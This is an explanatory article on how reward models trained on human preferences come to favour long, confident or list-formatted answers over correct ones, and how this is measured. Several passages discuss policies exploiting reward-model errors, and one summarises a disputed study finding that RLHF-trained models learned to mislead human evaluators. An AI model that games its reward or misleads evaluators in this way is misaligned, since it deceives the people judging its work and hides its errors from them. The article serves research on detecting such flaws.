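# Why reward models can prefer long explanations to correct answers, and how to detect it

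## What does a reward model's score mean on a task with a checkable answer?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number scoring how good the response is. Developers of language models build reward models because much of what they want from a response, such as helpfulness or clarity, can't be calculated with a formula. But people can say which of two responses they prefer, and a network can learn to predict those choices. Its score is then used in place of a human's judgment. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

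Some tasks are verifiable, meaning that a program can check whether a response is right. A math problem has a known answer, and a piece of code passes its tests or fails them. If the people who chose between responses tended to prefer long, detailed ones, the reward model can learn to reward length and detail, and may then score a long wrong solution above a short correct one. Whether that counts as a malfunction depends on what the score means, which the training procedure determines.

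### One problem, two solutions

Pens come only in packs of 12, at $3 a pack. What is the least a teacher can pay to get 100 pens?

Solution A: Eight packs hold 96 pens, so she needs 9. 9 × $3 = $27.

Solution B: First we find the price of a single pen. A pack of 12 pens costs $3, so one pen costs $3 ÷ 12 = $0.25. The teacher needs 100 pens, so we multiply the price of one pen by the number of pens: 100 × $0.25 = $25. We can check this by working backwards: $25 ÷ $0.25 = 100, which is exactly the number of pens she needs. The teacher therefore pays $25.

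Solution A is correct. Solution B's arithmetic and check are correct, but its answer is wrong because the shop does not split packs, so $25 buys only 96 pens. A hurried reader could easily pick B.

### From preference pairs to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of collecting the training data. Developers have a language model already trained on good example answers write two answers to each prompt, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. Sometimes another AI model does the labelling. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up a preference pair.

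To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

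The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all pairs. Suppose a labeller chose solution B, and the network currently scores A at 1.0 and B at 3.0. The margin in favour of the chosen response is 2 and the loss is 0.13. Had the network scored them the other way round, the loss would be 2.13. The strength of the correction also differs. As Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, shows, the gradient carries a weight of one minus the predicted probability, so the pair pulls on the network with weight 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Neither 27 nor 25 appears anywhere in this calculation.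 If the labeller picked B, training lifts B relative to A.

A reward model is usually a converted language model. Developers replace the output layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that maps the model's last internal state to a single number. Statisticians developed the underlying theory for a considerably different setting. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts the arena, where each player's ability is estimated from that player's matches, with the reward model, where one network has to score all prompts and responses. A given response typically appears only once in the data, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, so the network has to infer its score from features it shares with other responses. Those features can include correctness, and also length if it helped to predict the labels.

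### Why a single score is not a probability

Adding 10 to the scores of both solutions leaves the margin at 2, the predicted preference at 0.88, and the loss unchanged. More generally, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x fits the preference data exactly as well, even if the constant differs for every prompt. The data therefore determine the margins within a prompt but not the level of the scores.

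Developers often choose a zero point for the scores by convention. Some shift the scores so that they average zero. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, because they wanted to combine several reward models, and a median of scores offset by different constants is meaningless. Under such conventions, a score of zero still doesn't mean that an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong.

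Raw scores can be misleading, as an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, scored 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence, with a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Someone who applied the σ function to 4.47 and read the result as a probability of correctness would get 0.99 for a false statement. Only the differences between scores have a defined meaning, and here they are small. The model gives the short false sentence almost exactly even odds of being preferred to the correct one, and the long false sentence a 54% chance.

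The loss alone doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable, since *ResponseRank* finds comparisons meaningful only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. Scores may still line up reasonably well across similar prompts in practice, because one network scores every prompt. Even a perfect margin between two responses doesn't show whether either is right. For example, solution B should score comfortably higher than a solution that answers $250, even though both answers are wrong.

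A network can learn an absolute quantity if its labels are absolute. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that the free constant disappears when people label responses individually, for instance as factual or not. If a model is trained on preferences and an application needs a probability, Roitman recommends a separate calibration step.

### What developers do with the score

The simpler use is best-of-N selection, which does not change the policy. The policy generates N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a margin of 0.01 gives the same result as a margin of 5, and the constant C(x) has no effect. If the candidates are solutions A and B with the scores above, the teacher gets the answer $25.

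Reinforcement learning does change it. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this would carry the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

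where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For two responses to one prompt this means

new odds of B over A = old odds of B over A × e^((r(B) − r(A))/β).

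The constant cancels again, but the size of the margin now matters. Suppose the starting model writes solution A four times as often as solution B. With a margin of 2 in B's favour and β = 0.5, the odds shift by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and the ideal policy writes B almost fourteen times as often as A. Actual training only approximates this optimum. Still, the formula shows that the penalty can only slow the effect of a wrong score. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise note that the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point but does not address the reward model's errors directly.

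### Verifiers

An alternative for the pen problem is a verifier, a short program that extracts the final number from a solution, compares it with 27, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It gives A a 1 and B a 0, and scores each without comparing it to another response. For code, the verifier runs the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever they can, because the check takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and is harder for the policy to exploit than a learned score.

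According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning against rules or verifiers is now the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, while learned reward models are used for open-ended prompts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another option for open-ended prompts, called rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model checks the criteria one at a time, and a formula combines the results into a reward.

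Learned rewards still have some use in math and code, though. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 began with verifiable rewards and later added example-based and preference-based training to improve the model's language. Learned rewards also remain useful because a verifier needs a reference answer or a set of tests, and a user who asks a new question usually supplies neither. Best-of-N selection on that question has to rely on some other signal.

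Verifiers make mistakes too. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 2,000 human-labeled responses, half of them correct. A widely used rule-based checker, math-verify, classified 83.6% of the responses with numeric answers correctly, but only 8.6% of those with free-text answers. The best language model, given the reference answer alongside the response, reached 95.8% over all answer types. A verifier's score of 1 is therefore good but fallible evidence that a response is correct, and considerably better evidence when the answer is a number than when it is a phrase.

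### Calibrated to what?

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast of rain. A reward model's σ(margin) is also a forecast for each pair of responses. Testing its calibration requires specifying the event being forecast, which on a verifiable task could be either that labellers prefer the response or that the response is correct.

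Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 pairs like the one above, each with one right and one wrong solution, and scores the longer solution 2 points higher in every pair. That margin predicts that labellers will choose the longer solution 88% of the time. If they choose it in 880 pairs, the model is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of preference. But if a verifier finds that the longer solution is correct in only 300 pairs, 0.88 is too high by 58 percentage points as a probability of correctness. Collecting more labels from the same people would not reduce this error, because the model already predicts their choices accurately.

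The Bradley-Terry model can fit labellers' choices exactly even when those choices consistently favour something other than correctness. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives the condition under which a single score per response can reproduce the choices exactly. For any three responses X, Y and Z, the log-odds of preferring X to Y plus those of preferring Y to Z must equal those of preferring X to Z. A steady habit, such as a taste for a familiar format, meets this condition. The scores then combine the habit with the labellers' considered judgement, and the ranking flips wherever the habit outweighs the judgement. In the pen problem, if labellers skim, correctness might add 1 point to a response's score and a fully worked layout 3 points, which would put B ahead by 2.

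On math, the two targets should coincide for labellers who check every solution, since nobody who noticed the mistake in B would choose it. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) adopt a version of this assumption in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*: expert humans would always prefer a correct answer. How far it carries over to ordinary labels is an empirical question, and their data are relevant to it. They scored the same reward models in two ways. The first was how well a model predicted votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The second was how often it picked the correct response from a pair in which a program had found one correct and one incorrect, using code problems from the MBPP-Plus test set and math problems from the MATH test set. Guessing gives about 50% on either.

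| Reward model | Votes on code prompts | Correct program | Votes on math prompts | Correct math answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.9% | 68% | 68.6% | 79% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 63.5% | 44% | 61.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.8% | 74% | 59.0% | 68% |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 61.4% | 31% | 57.5% | 50% |

NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favours the longer response, predicted users' votes on code prompts slightly better than OffsetBias did, but it chose the correct program in 31% of pairs, against 74% for OffsetBias. InternLM2-7B-Reward also beat OffsetBias on votes and fell below chance on programs. The comparison is imperfect because the votes concern users' own prompts and answers from different language models, while the correctness pairs come from test sets and pair up answers from a single model. However, a difference in difficulty alone would tend to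 move every model's accuracy in the same direction, and on code the accuracies moved in opposite directions. Athene-RM-70B did well on every measure, so predicting votes need not conflict with choosing correct answers.

Whether a developer should care more about a reward model's accuracy on votes or on correctness depends on the purpose. When Frick and colleagues trained language models with nine of these reward models and tested the results with Arena users, accuracy on votes predicted the users' verdicts better than accuracy on correctness did. A score calibrated to preference may be right for a product that depends on user ratings, but it is the wrong target for a math solver, even if the reward model predicts preferences well.

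Newer evidence suggests that math is a difficult case for calibration in general. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) took reward models from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, converted their scores for four candidate responses into probabilities, and measured how well these matched the outcomes. Overall, better calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. This link was among the weakest for math and following precise instructions, and strongest for safety and staying on topic. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence may match correctness less closely in the first two categories because a small error can ruin the whole response. Solution B fits that description because its only error is one overlooked condition.

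## Why does training on preferences teach a model to reward length?

In most open preference datasets, labellers preferred the longer response somewhat more often than the shorter one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer response won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three such datasets. Length therefore helps predict the labels, and it is easy for a network to learn. The reward models trained on these datasets favoured length far more strongly than the labellers did.

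### How often the longer response wins

The labels in the three datasets come from different sources. WebGPT contains 19,600 human-labelled comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums and counts the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD has no human labellers. A language model wrote both responses, and the one written under a prompt asking for unhelpful output counts as rejected. RLCD has the largest imbalance of the three, so careless readers can't be the whole explanation. A language model tends to write more when told to be helpful.

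In most other datasets, preferred responses also tend to be longer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160 in votes from Chatbot Arena. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did the labelling, the averages were 198 and 175. The AI company Anthropic built the HH dataset from human comparisons of chatbot responses, and the preferred response was longer in 58% of the HH test pairs used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The difference can also be tiny. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports averages of 956 characters for preferred responses and 940 for rejected ones, a gap of about three words.

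AI labellers show the pattern too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries of the same articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The summaries were first drafts whose length was not controlled, so the longer ones may also have covered more of the article. The 74% figure is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the judges' preference for length, but it gives little reason to expect that replacing people with AI judges would remove the imbalance.

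### From a mild imbalance to a strong preference

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from a language model with 7 billion parameters. They then generated eight responses to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means that reward rises in a straight line with length. They also removed pairs from the data until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one at each difference in length, then repeated the training on this balanced data.

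| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Length–reward correlation | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

WebGPT had the smallest imbalance but produced the strongest correlation. Always choosing the longer response would have matched the WebGPT labels 55.7% of the time, so the trained network was only about six percentage points more accurate than this rule. Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, which is good evidence that the imbalance caused it there. On WebGPT, balancing also removed most of the network's advantage over guessing, although some of that loss may come from training on fewer pairs. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, so something other than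 how often the longer response won must sustain it, perhaps features of helpful writing that come with length.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 outputs with a reward model trained on the HH data and plotted the scores against the logarithm of length. Here too, longer outputs tend to score higher. The researchers interpret length as a confounder because it influences the labels and also correlates with the qualities people want, so a network can't easily separate length from those qualities. The plot is weaker evidence than the correlations above because it pools different prompts. Some prompts call for longer answers, and scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable. Comparing eight responses to the same prompt avoids both problems.

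Singhal and colleagues also tracked the margin of each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs it stayed close to zero, so the network never learned to tell the preferred response from the rejected one. In most of the pairs with large margins, the preferred response was the longer one. When the network confidently scored the rejected response higher, that response was nearly always the longer one. They interpret this as evidence that a small number of easy pairs, where length alone is enough to identify the preferred response, had a disproportionate influence on what the network learned.

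These experiments used small models from 2023. The newer reward models that Zhao and colleagues trained on the HH data show a milder version of the effect. The one built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the labellers in 80.7% of the pairs where they preferred the longer response and 56.9% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter. The one built on Gemma2-9B agreed in 80.9% and 47.6%. The labellers preferred the longer response in 58% of all pairs, so the Qwen model must have picked it in roughly 65% and the Gemma model in roughly 69%.

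Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve of reward against length. The reward rises steeply up to about 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), then flattens or dips slightly. Expanding an answer from one line to a paragraph therefore raises its score much more than expanding it from one page to two. Solution A to the pen problem has fewer than 20 words, so it would fall near the bottom of the steep part.

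### Why labellers choose longer answers

Often the longer answer is better. It may cover a case that the shorter one leaves out, or give the reasons behind a recommendation. Someone who reads both carefully and picks the longer one for its content is right to do so, but the label doesn't record why they picked it.

Checking an answer also takes work, while its length is visible at a glance. For example, a reader can spot the mistake in solution B only by going back to the question. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares answers from language models, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting.

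*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that in pairwise comparisons of medical answers, the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones. Preference was also negatively associated with the criteria that matter most for patient safety.

Even experts are unreliable when they compare a single pair of answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare them. In single comparisons, the lawyers' choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time. Combining many comparisons recovered the order well, but a reward model trains on single labels. Yang and colleagues also point out that high agreement between raters doesn't guarantee good judgments, since the raters may all be responding to the same surface features. Discarding the pairs on which labellers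 disagree could therefore leave a shared preference for length in the data.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accept a language model's wrong answers before and after it is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge the answer, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew which outputs came from before the training and which came from after.

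| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Reward model trained on judgments of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The figures from before training matter most for the quality of labels, because nobody had yet optimised the outputs against a reward. Paid evaluators accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers and 30% of the wrong programs. The readers used their full three minutes, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. The programmers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, mostly simple ones. Their verdicts correlated more closely with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49), so they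 were judging by an easily checked sign of correctness. Wen and colleagues did not vary length, so their experiment shows how often people miss errors but not that length makes them do so.

The rise in accepted errors after training is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The language model being trained received only the opening, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to be right. When they supplied the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training with the reward model based on Arena votes raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study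 or retrain on the programming task. Their main finding on that task was that the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The rise in accepted errors is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. The criticism applies less to the figures from before training, because the evaluators had the passage.

How developers question labellers may also matter. Each GPT-4 label in UltraFeedback is the average of separate scores for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues found weaker length and format preferences there than in their other datasets, and suggest that the separate scores are the reason. This is plausible, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

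### Two cues in competition

A small calculation shows how labels like these can lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the model compares responses using only two cues. The first is length, and the longer response is the preferred one in 60% of the training pairs, in line with the figures above. The second is whatever the network can detect about correctness, which points to the preferred response in 58% of pairs. Assume also that the cues are independent given the label, so that among pairs with the same label, knowing which response is longer gives no information about which one the correctness cue points to.

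Under this assumption the evidence adds up in log-odds. A cue that is right with frequency p contributes ln(p / (1 − p)) to the margin of the response it favours:

length: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

correctness cue: ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.323

When a long wrong answer is compared with a short correct one and the correctness cue favors the correct answer, the wrong answer leads by 0.405 − 0.323 = 0.082. Its predicted probability of winning is σ(0.082), or about 0.52. If the correctness cue were right 80% of the time, it would contribute 1.386, which would change the margin to −0.981 and lower that probability to about 0.27.

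A reward model generally relies on the cue that more reliably predicts the label, whether or not that cue predicts the truth. Even a lead of 0.082 makes best-of-N selection between these two answers return the wrong one every time.

The same reasoning accounts for much of the amplification that Singhal and colleagues measured. When two responses differ only in length by the network's measures, the longer one scores 0.405 higher and ranks first in every such pair, even though labellers would choose it in only 60%. A network that had learned the labellers' preference for length exactly would therefore still produce a ranking that follows length closely wherever its other cues don't distinguish the responses.

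The 58% in the example can come from a combination of labeller and network errors. Suppose labellers choose the correct response in 70% of pairs, and the network's cue also identifies the correct response in 70%, with independent mistakes. The cue then agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. If the labellers made no mistakes, the agreement would rise to 70% and the cue's contribution to 0.847, enough to put the short correct answer first. A network that detected correctness perfectly would achieve the same with the original labellers. Better labels can therefore partly substitute for a better ability to check answers, and vice versa, but length can outweigh correctness when both are poor.

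A cue can affect a reward model even if it appears in few training pairs. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback comparisons, then added artificial pairs in which the responses differed only in whether they had a list, and the one with the list was always labelled as preferred. Without the additions, the reward model favoured the version with a list 51% of the time. Additions amounting to 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, raised this to 77.5%. For bold text, the same share raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs were few, but they consistently favoured the cue, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them.

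Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but real cues overlap. Long answers contain more lists, for example, so adding the log-odds of length and lists would count some of the same evidence twice.

### Do people want length, or what comes with it?

If labellers choose long answers for their content, they should stop preferring them when the extra words add no content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, rewrite each answer to be longer while changing nothing else, and then shorten the long version. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer, so that any other side effects of rewriting would be present in both versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preference was used.

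People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference pairs, preferred it in 60.1% on average. The human figure comes from at most 100 pairs, and the judges often disagreed, but the gap is wide and the two figures are on opposite sides of 50%. People can dislike padding and still prefer longer responses in ordinary data, where extra length usually brings extra content. The reward models learned to reward length even when the extra content was missing.

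Bharadwaj and colleagues ran similar tests on list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. Across these four features and length, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. They then examined 2,500 of the training pairs. Labellers had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one response was formatted as a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. If a list cue of that strength were independent of length, it would add 0.641 to the 0.405 from the example, and the two together would outweigh a correctness cue that was right up to 74% of the time. Overlap between lists and length would lower that percentage.

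The training data explain the preference for length itself less clearly. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the correlation between length and the labels was about the same in the training pairs as among their own judges, who disliked the padded versions. The models may therefore have learned to favor length indirectly, from lists and other features that make a response longer, rather than from a surplus of long winners. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained reward models on the same collection in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). They hold that surface cues do predict the labels there, and they attribute the bias jointly to the data and to a learning process that exploits and perhaps exaggerates those cues.

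### When length is a fair signal

Some relation between reward and length is justified. Zhao and colleagues, whose method aims to remove the relation, concede in their limitations section that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero. In summaries and answers to open-ended questions, people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one. Users also sometimes ask for a long answer.

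In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that how much length should influence the reward depends on the question. They call a request such as "Explain to me like I'm five" length-sensitive because it calls for detail, and a question about what makes garlic taste spicy length-neutral because it calls for a direct answer. On WebGPT, their ordinary reward model contradicted the labels in 64% of the length-neutral pairs and 19% of the length-sensitive ones. Two methods that suppress the influence of length lowered its overall accuracy from 62.2% to 59.1% and 57.9%.

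Bu and colleagues classified each pair by the labeller's choice rather than by the question, counting it as length-neutral if the labeller had chosen the shorter response and length-sensitive otherwise. The 64% and 19% therefore show that the reward model leans towards long responses, but not that there are two kinds of question. The drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the test labels come from the same people as the training labels. Ignoring length makes their choices harder to predict whether they chose long answers for good reasons or out of habit. More relevant evidence comes from a comparison of human ratings across topics such as academic advice, baking and law, in which the link between length and rating was stronger for some topics than for others. Bu and colleagues also report that the exaggerated preference for length did not appear in every combination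 of model and dataset they tried.

For open-ended questions, a correlation of zero is the wrong target, and nobody knows exactly what the right one is. Verifiable tasks are easier because correctness provides a standard that doesn't depend on the labellers. A student may reasonably prefer a fully worked solution that arrives at $27 to the terse solution A, and a reward model does no harm by scoring the worked solution higher. But it does do harm if it scores a wrong answer of $25 above the correct $27 because the wrong answer includes working.

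## What does a reward model respond to when it cannot check the answer?

The calculation with two cues assumed that the network was only moderately good at recognising a correct answer, which is why length could outweigh correctness. That assumption is realistic for many math problems because of how a reward model arrives at its score.

### Why correctness is hard to detect

A reward model normally reads the prompt and the response once and returns a number. A student checking the pen problem can write down how many packs the teacher needs and compare that with the solution, but the reward model has to do any such work within a fixed number of layers as it processes the text, without writing anything down. A written solution makes this easier because the model can compare each step with the one before, whereas it would have to solve the problem itself to judge a bare "27".

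Language models can also work through a problem before judging a response. *Libra* (2025) prompts a judge model to write its own answer first, then compare the response with it and give a correctness score from 0 to 4. The judge may still get the problem wrong, but it can use many more tokens on a hard problem than on an easy one.

The part of a response that determines whether it is correct may also be very short. In the Schrödinger's cat example, changing one word made the statement false but lowered its score by only 0.01. Solution B to the pen problem is even harder to judge. The same text would be correct if the shop sold single pens at the same rate, so the error lies entirely in how the answer relates to one clause of the question. The features B shares with good solutions, such as a clear plan, correct arithmetic and a check at the end, appear throughout the text.

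Training does little to teach the network a harder distinction when an easier one already fits the label. If layout and length alone give the preferred response a probability of 0.88, the pair's gradient is scaled by only 0.12 (1 − 0.88), whether or not the network has detected the error in the other response. The network learns most about correctness from pairs where the surface cues are equal or favour the wrong answer.

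Correctness can strongly affect a reward model's score when the answer is a fact that the network has stored. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested a reward model built on Qwen3-32B with five answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?". The one-word answer "Rome" scored highest. With "It is Rome", the score fell during the first two words and rose sharply when the name appeared. Adding the true remark that Rome is known as The Eternal City lowered the score, which then partly recovered. Calling Rome The City of Love or adding "GA", which turns the answer into a town in Georgia, also lowered the score. This is only one easy question, and recognising "Rome" doesn't take the calculation that recognising $27 does, but it shows that a reward model doesn't always favour extra words.

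### Scoring a solution without the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the scores of math solutions depend on the question. The four reward models it tested were trained on labels of correct and incorrect, so a labeller's taste for long answers can't explain the results. One was an outcome reward model, which gives a whole solution one score. The other three were process reward models, which score each step, and the researchers used the score of the last step. Two of the four models came from the Skywork series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the other two were built on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion each. The problems came from five test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500, GaoKao-2023-En, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench (competition problems).

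In the first experiments, a small math model wrote 32 solutions to each question. The researchers scored them with the smaller Skywork model, edited the input, scored them again and recorded the absolute change. They made six edits:

- removing the question
- removing the first half of the solution's steps
- removing the second half
- removing all steps and leaving only the final answer
- pairing the solution with a different question
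- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones.

Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing the second half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most, particularly on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Of the three edits to the question, changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K, and substituting a different question had a moderate one. Xu and colleagues' density plots support this ordering but don't give an average size for each effect. They also compared the model's rankings of solutions before and after each edit, and removing the question changed the rankings least.

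The table shows the effects as measured by best-of-N selection. It gives how often the reward model chose a correct solution from eight candidates, averaged over four of the test sets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the candidates for the Skywork models, and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters generated those for the other two.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | First half of steps removed | Second half removed | Different question |
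|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1, outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1, process | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% | 23.2% |

Removing the question lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points, which Xu and colleagues call minimal. But selection had raised accuracy by only 1.8 to 10.4 points, so the loss was between about a tenth of the gain, for the smaller Skywork model, and two fifths, for the larger one. The Skywork figures are also noisy. On MATH500, the smaller model chose correctly more often without the question (86.4%) than with it (84.6%), probably by chance.

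The results from Xu and colleagues support the claim that reward models can compute much of a useful score from the solution alone. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that reward models put structural consistency before causal correctness. The narrower claim isn't surprising, because solutions usually repeat the numbers from the question, and many mistakes, such as arithmetic slips, are visible without the question. A human examiner who saw only the solution could also find many of these mistakes, but not the one in solution B.

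When the models were given a different question, both Llama models behaved roughly as a good grader should. A solution to one question is normally wrong as an answer to another, so a good grader should give all eight candidates low scores and choose among them about as well as chance. The Llama models' results fell to about the level without selection. This drop was larger than when the question was missing, so they were not simply ignoring the question. The smaller Skywork model kept part of its small advantage even with the wrong question, which suggests that it largely overlooked the mismatch.

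Changing the numbers in the question comes closest to a direct test of correctness. The solution stays well formed but is wrong for the new question, and the scores changed strongly. However, a network can detect this mismatch by comparing the numbers in the question and the solution, without following the reasoning. Solution B is wrong even though its 12, $3 and 100 all match the question. A stricter test would use errors like this one, which can be detected only by following the reasoning.

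### Confident wording

The tone of a response is another cue that takes no calculation to detect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used RewardBench, a benchmark of almost 3,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, to test its effect. They made two copies of the same response and added a line stating a confidence level to each, with a random number from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The prompt asked for this rating of how accurate or helpful the answer was.

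The reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored the copy with the higher number above the other for 97% of the preferred responses and 87% of the rejected ones. When the researchers gave the preferred response in each pair a low number and the rejected one a high number, ArmoRM's agreement with the benchmark's labels fell from 92% to 41%. The effect was weaker in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained directly on preference pairs, whose own probabilities serve as a reward. It chose the copy with the higher number for 59% of the rejected responses, and its agreement fell from 75% to 64%.

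All fifteen reward models in the study tended to prefer high confidence numbers under this instruction. One of them, OffsetBias, chose the correct program more often than the other models in Frick and colleagues' table, but it preferred the higher number on 87% of the rejected responses. A model can therefore be relatively good at choosing correct code and still have a strong bias towards high stated confidence.

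Much of the effect depends on the instruction, though. Without it, ArmoRM preferred the higher number on only 53% of the rejected responses, and it agreed with the labels on 89% of the reversed pairs. Thirteen of the fifteen models still favoured the higher number on rejected responses, but usually by less. RewardBench also covers chat and safety, where a rejected response may not contain a factual error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an uninformative number can change the ranking, but weaker evidence about wrong answers in particular.

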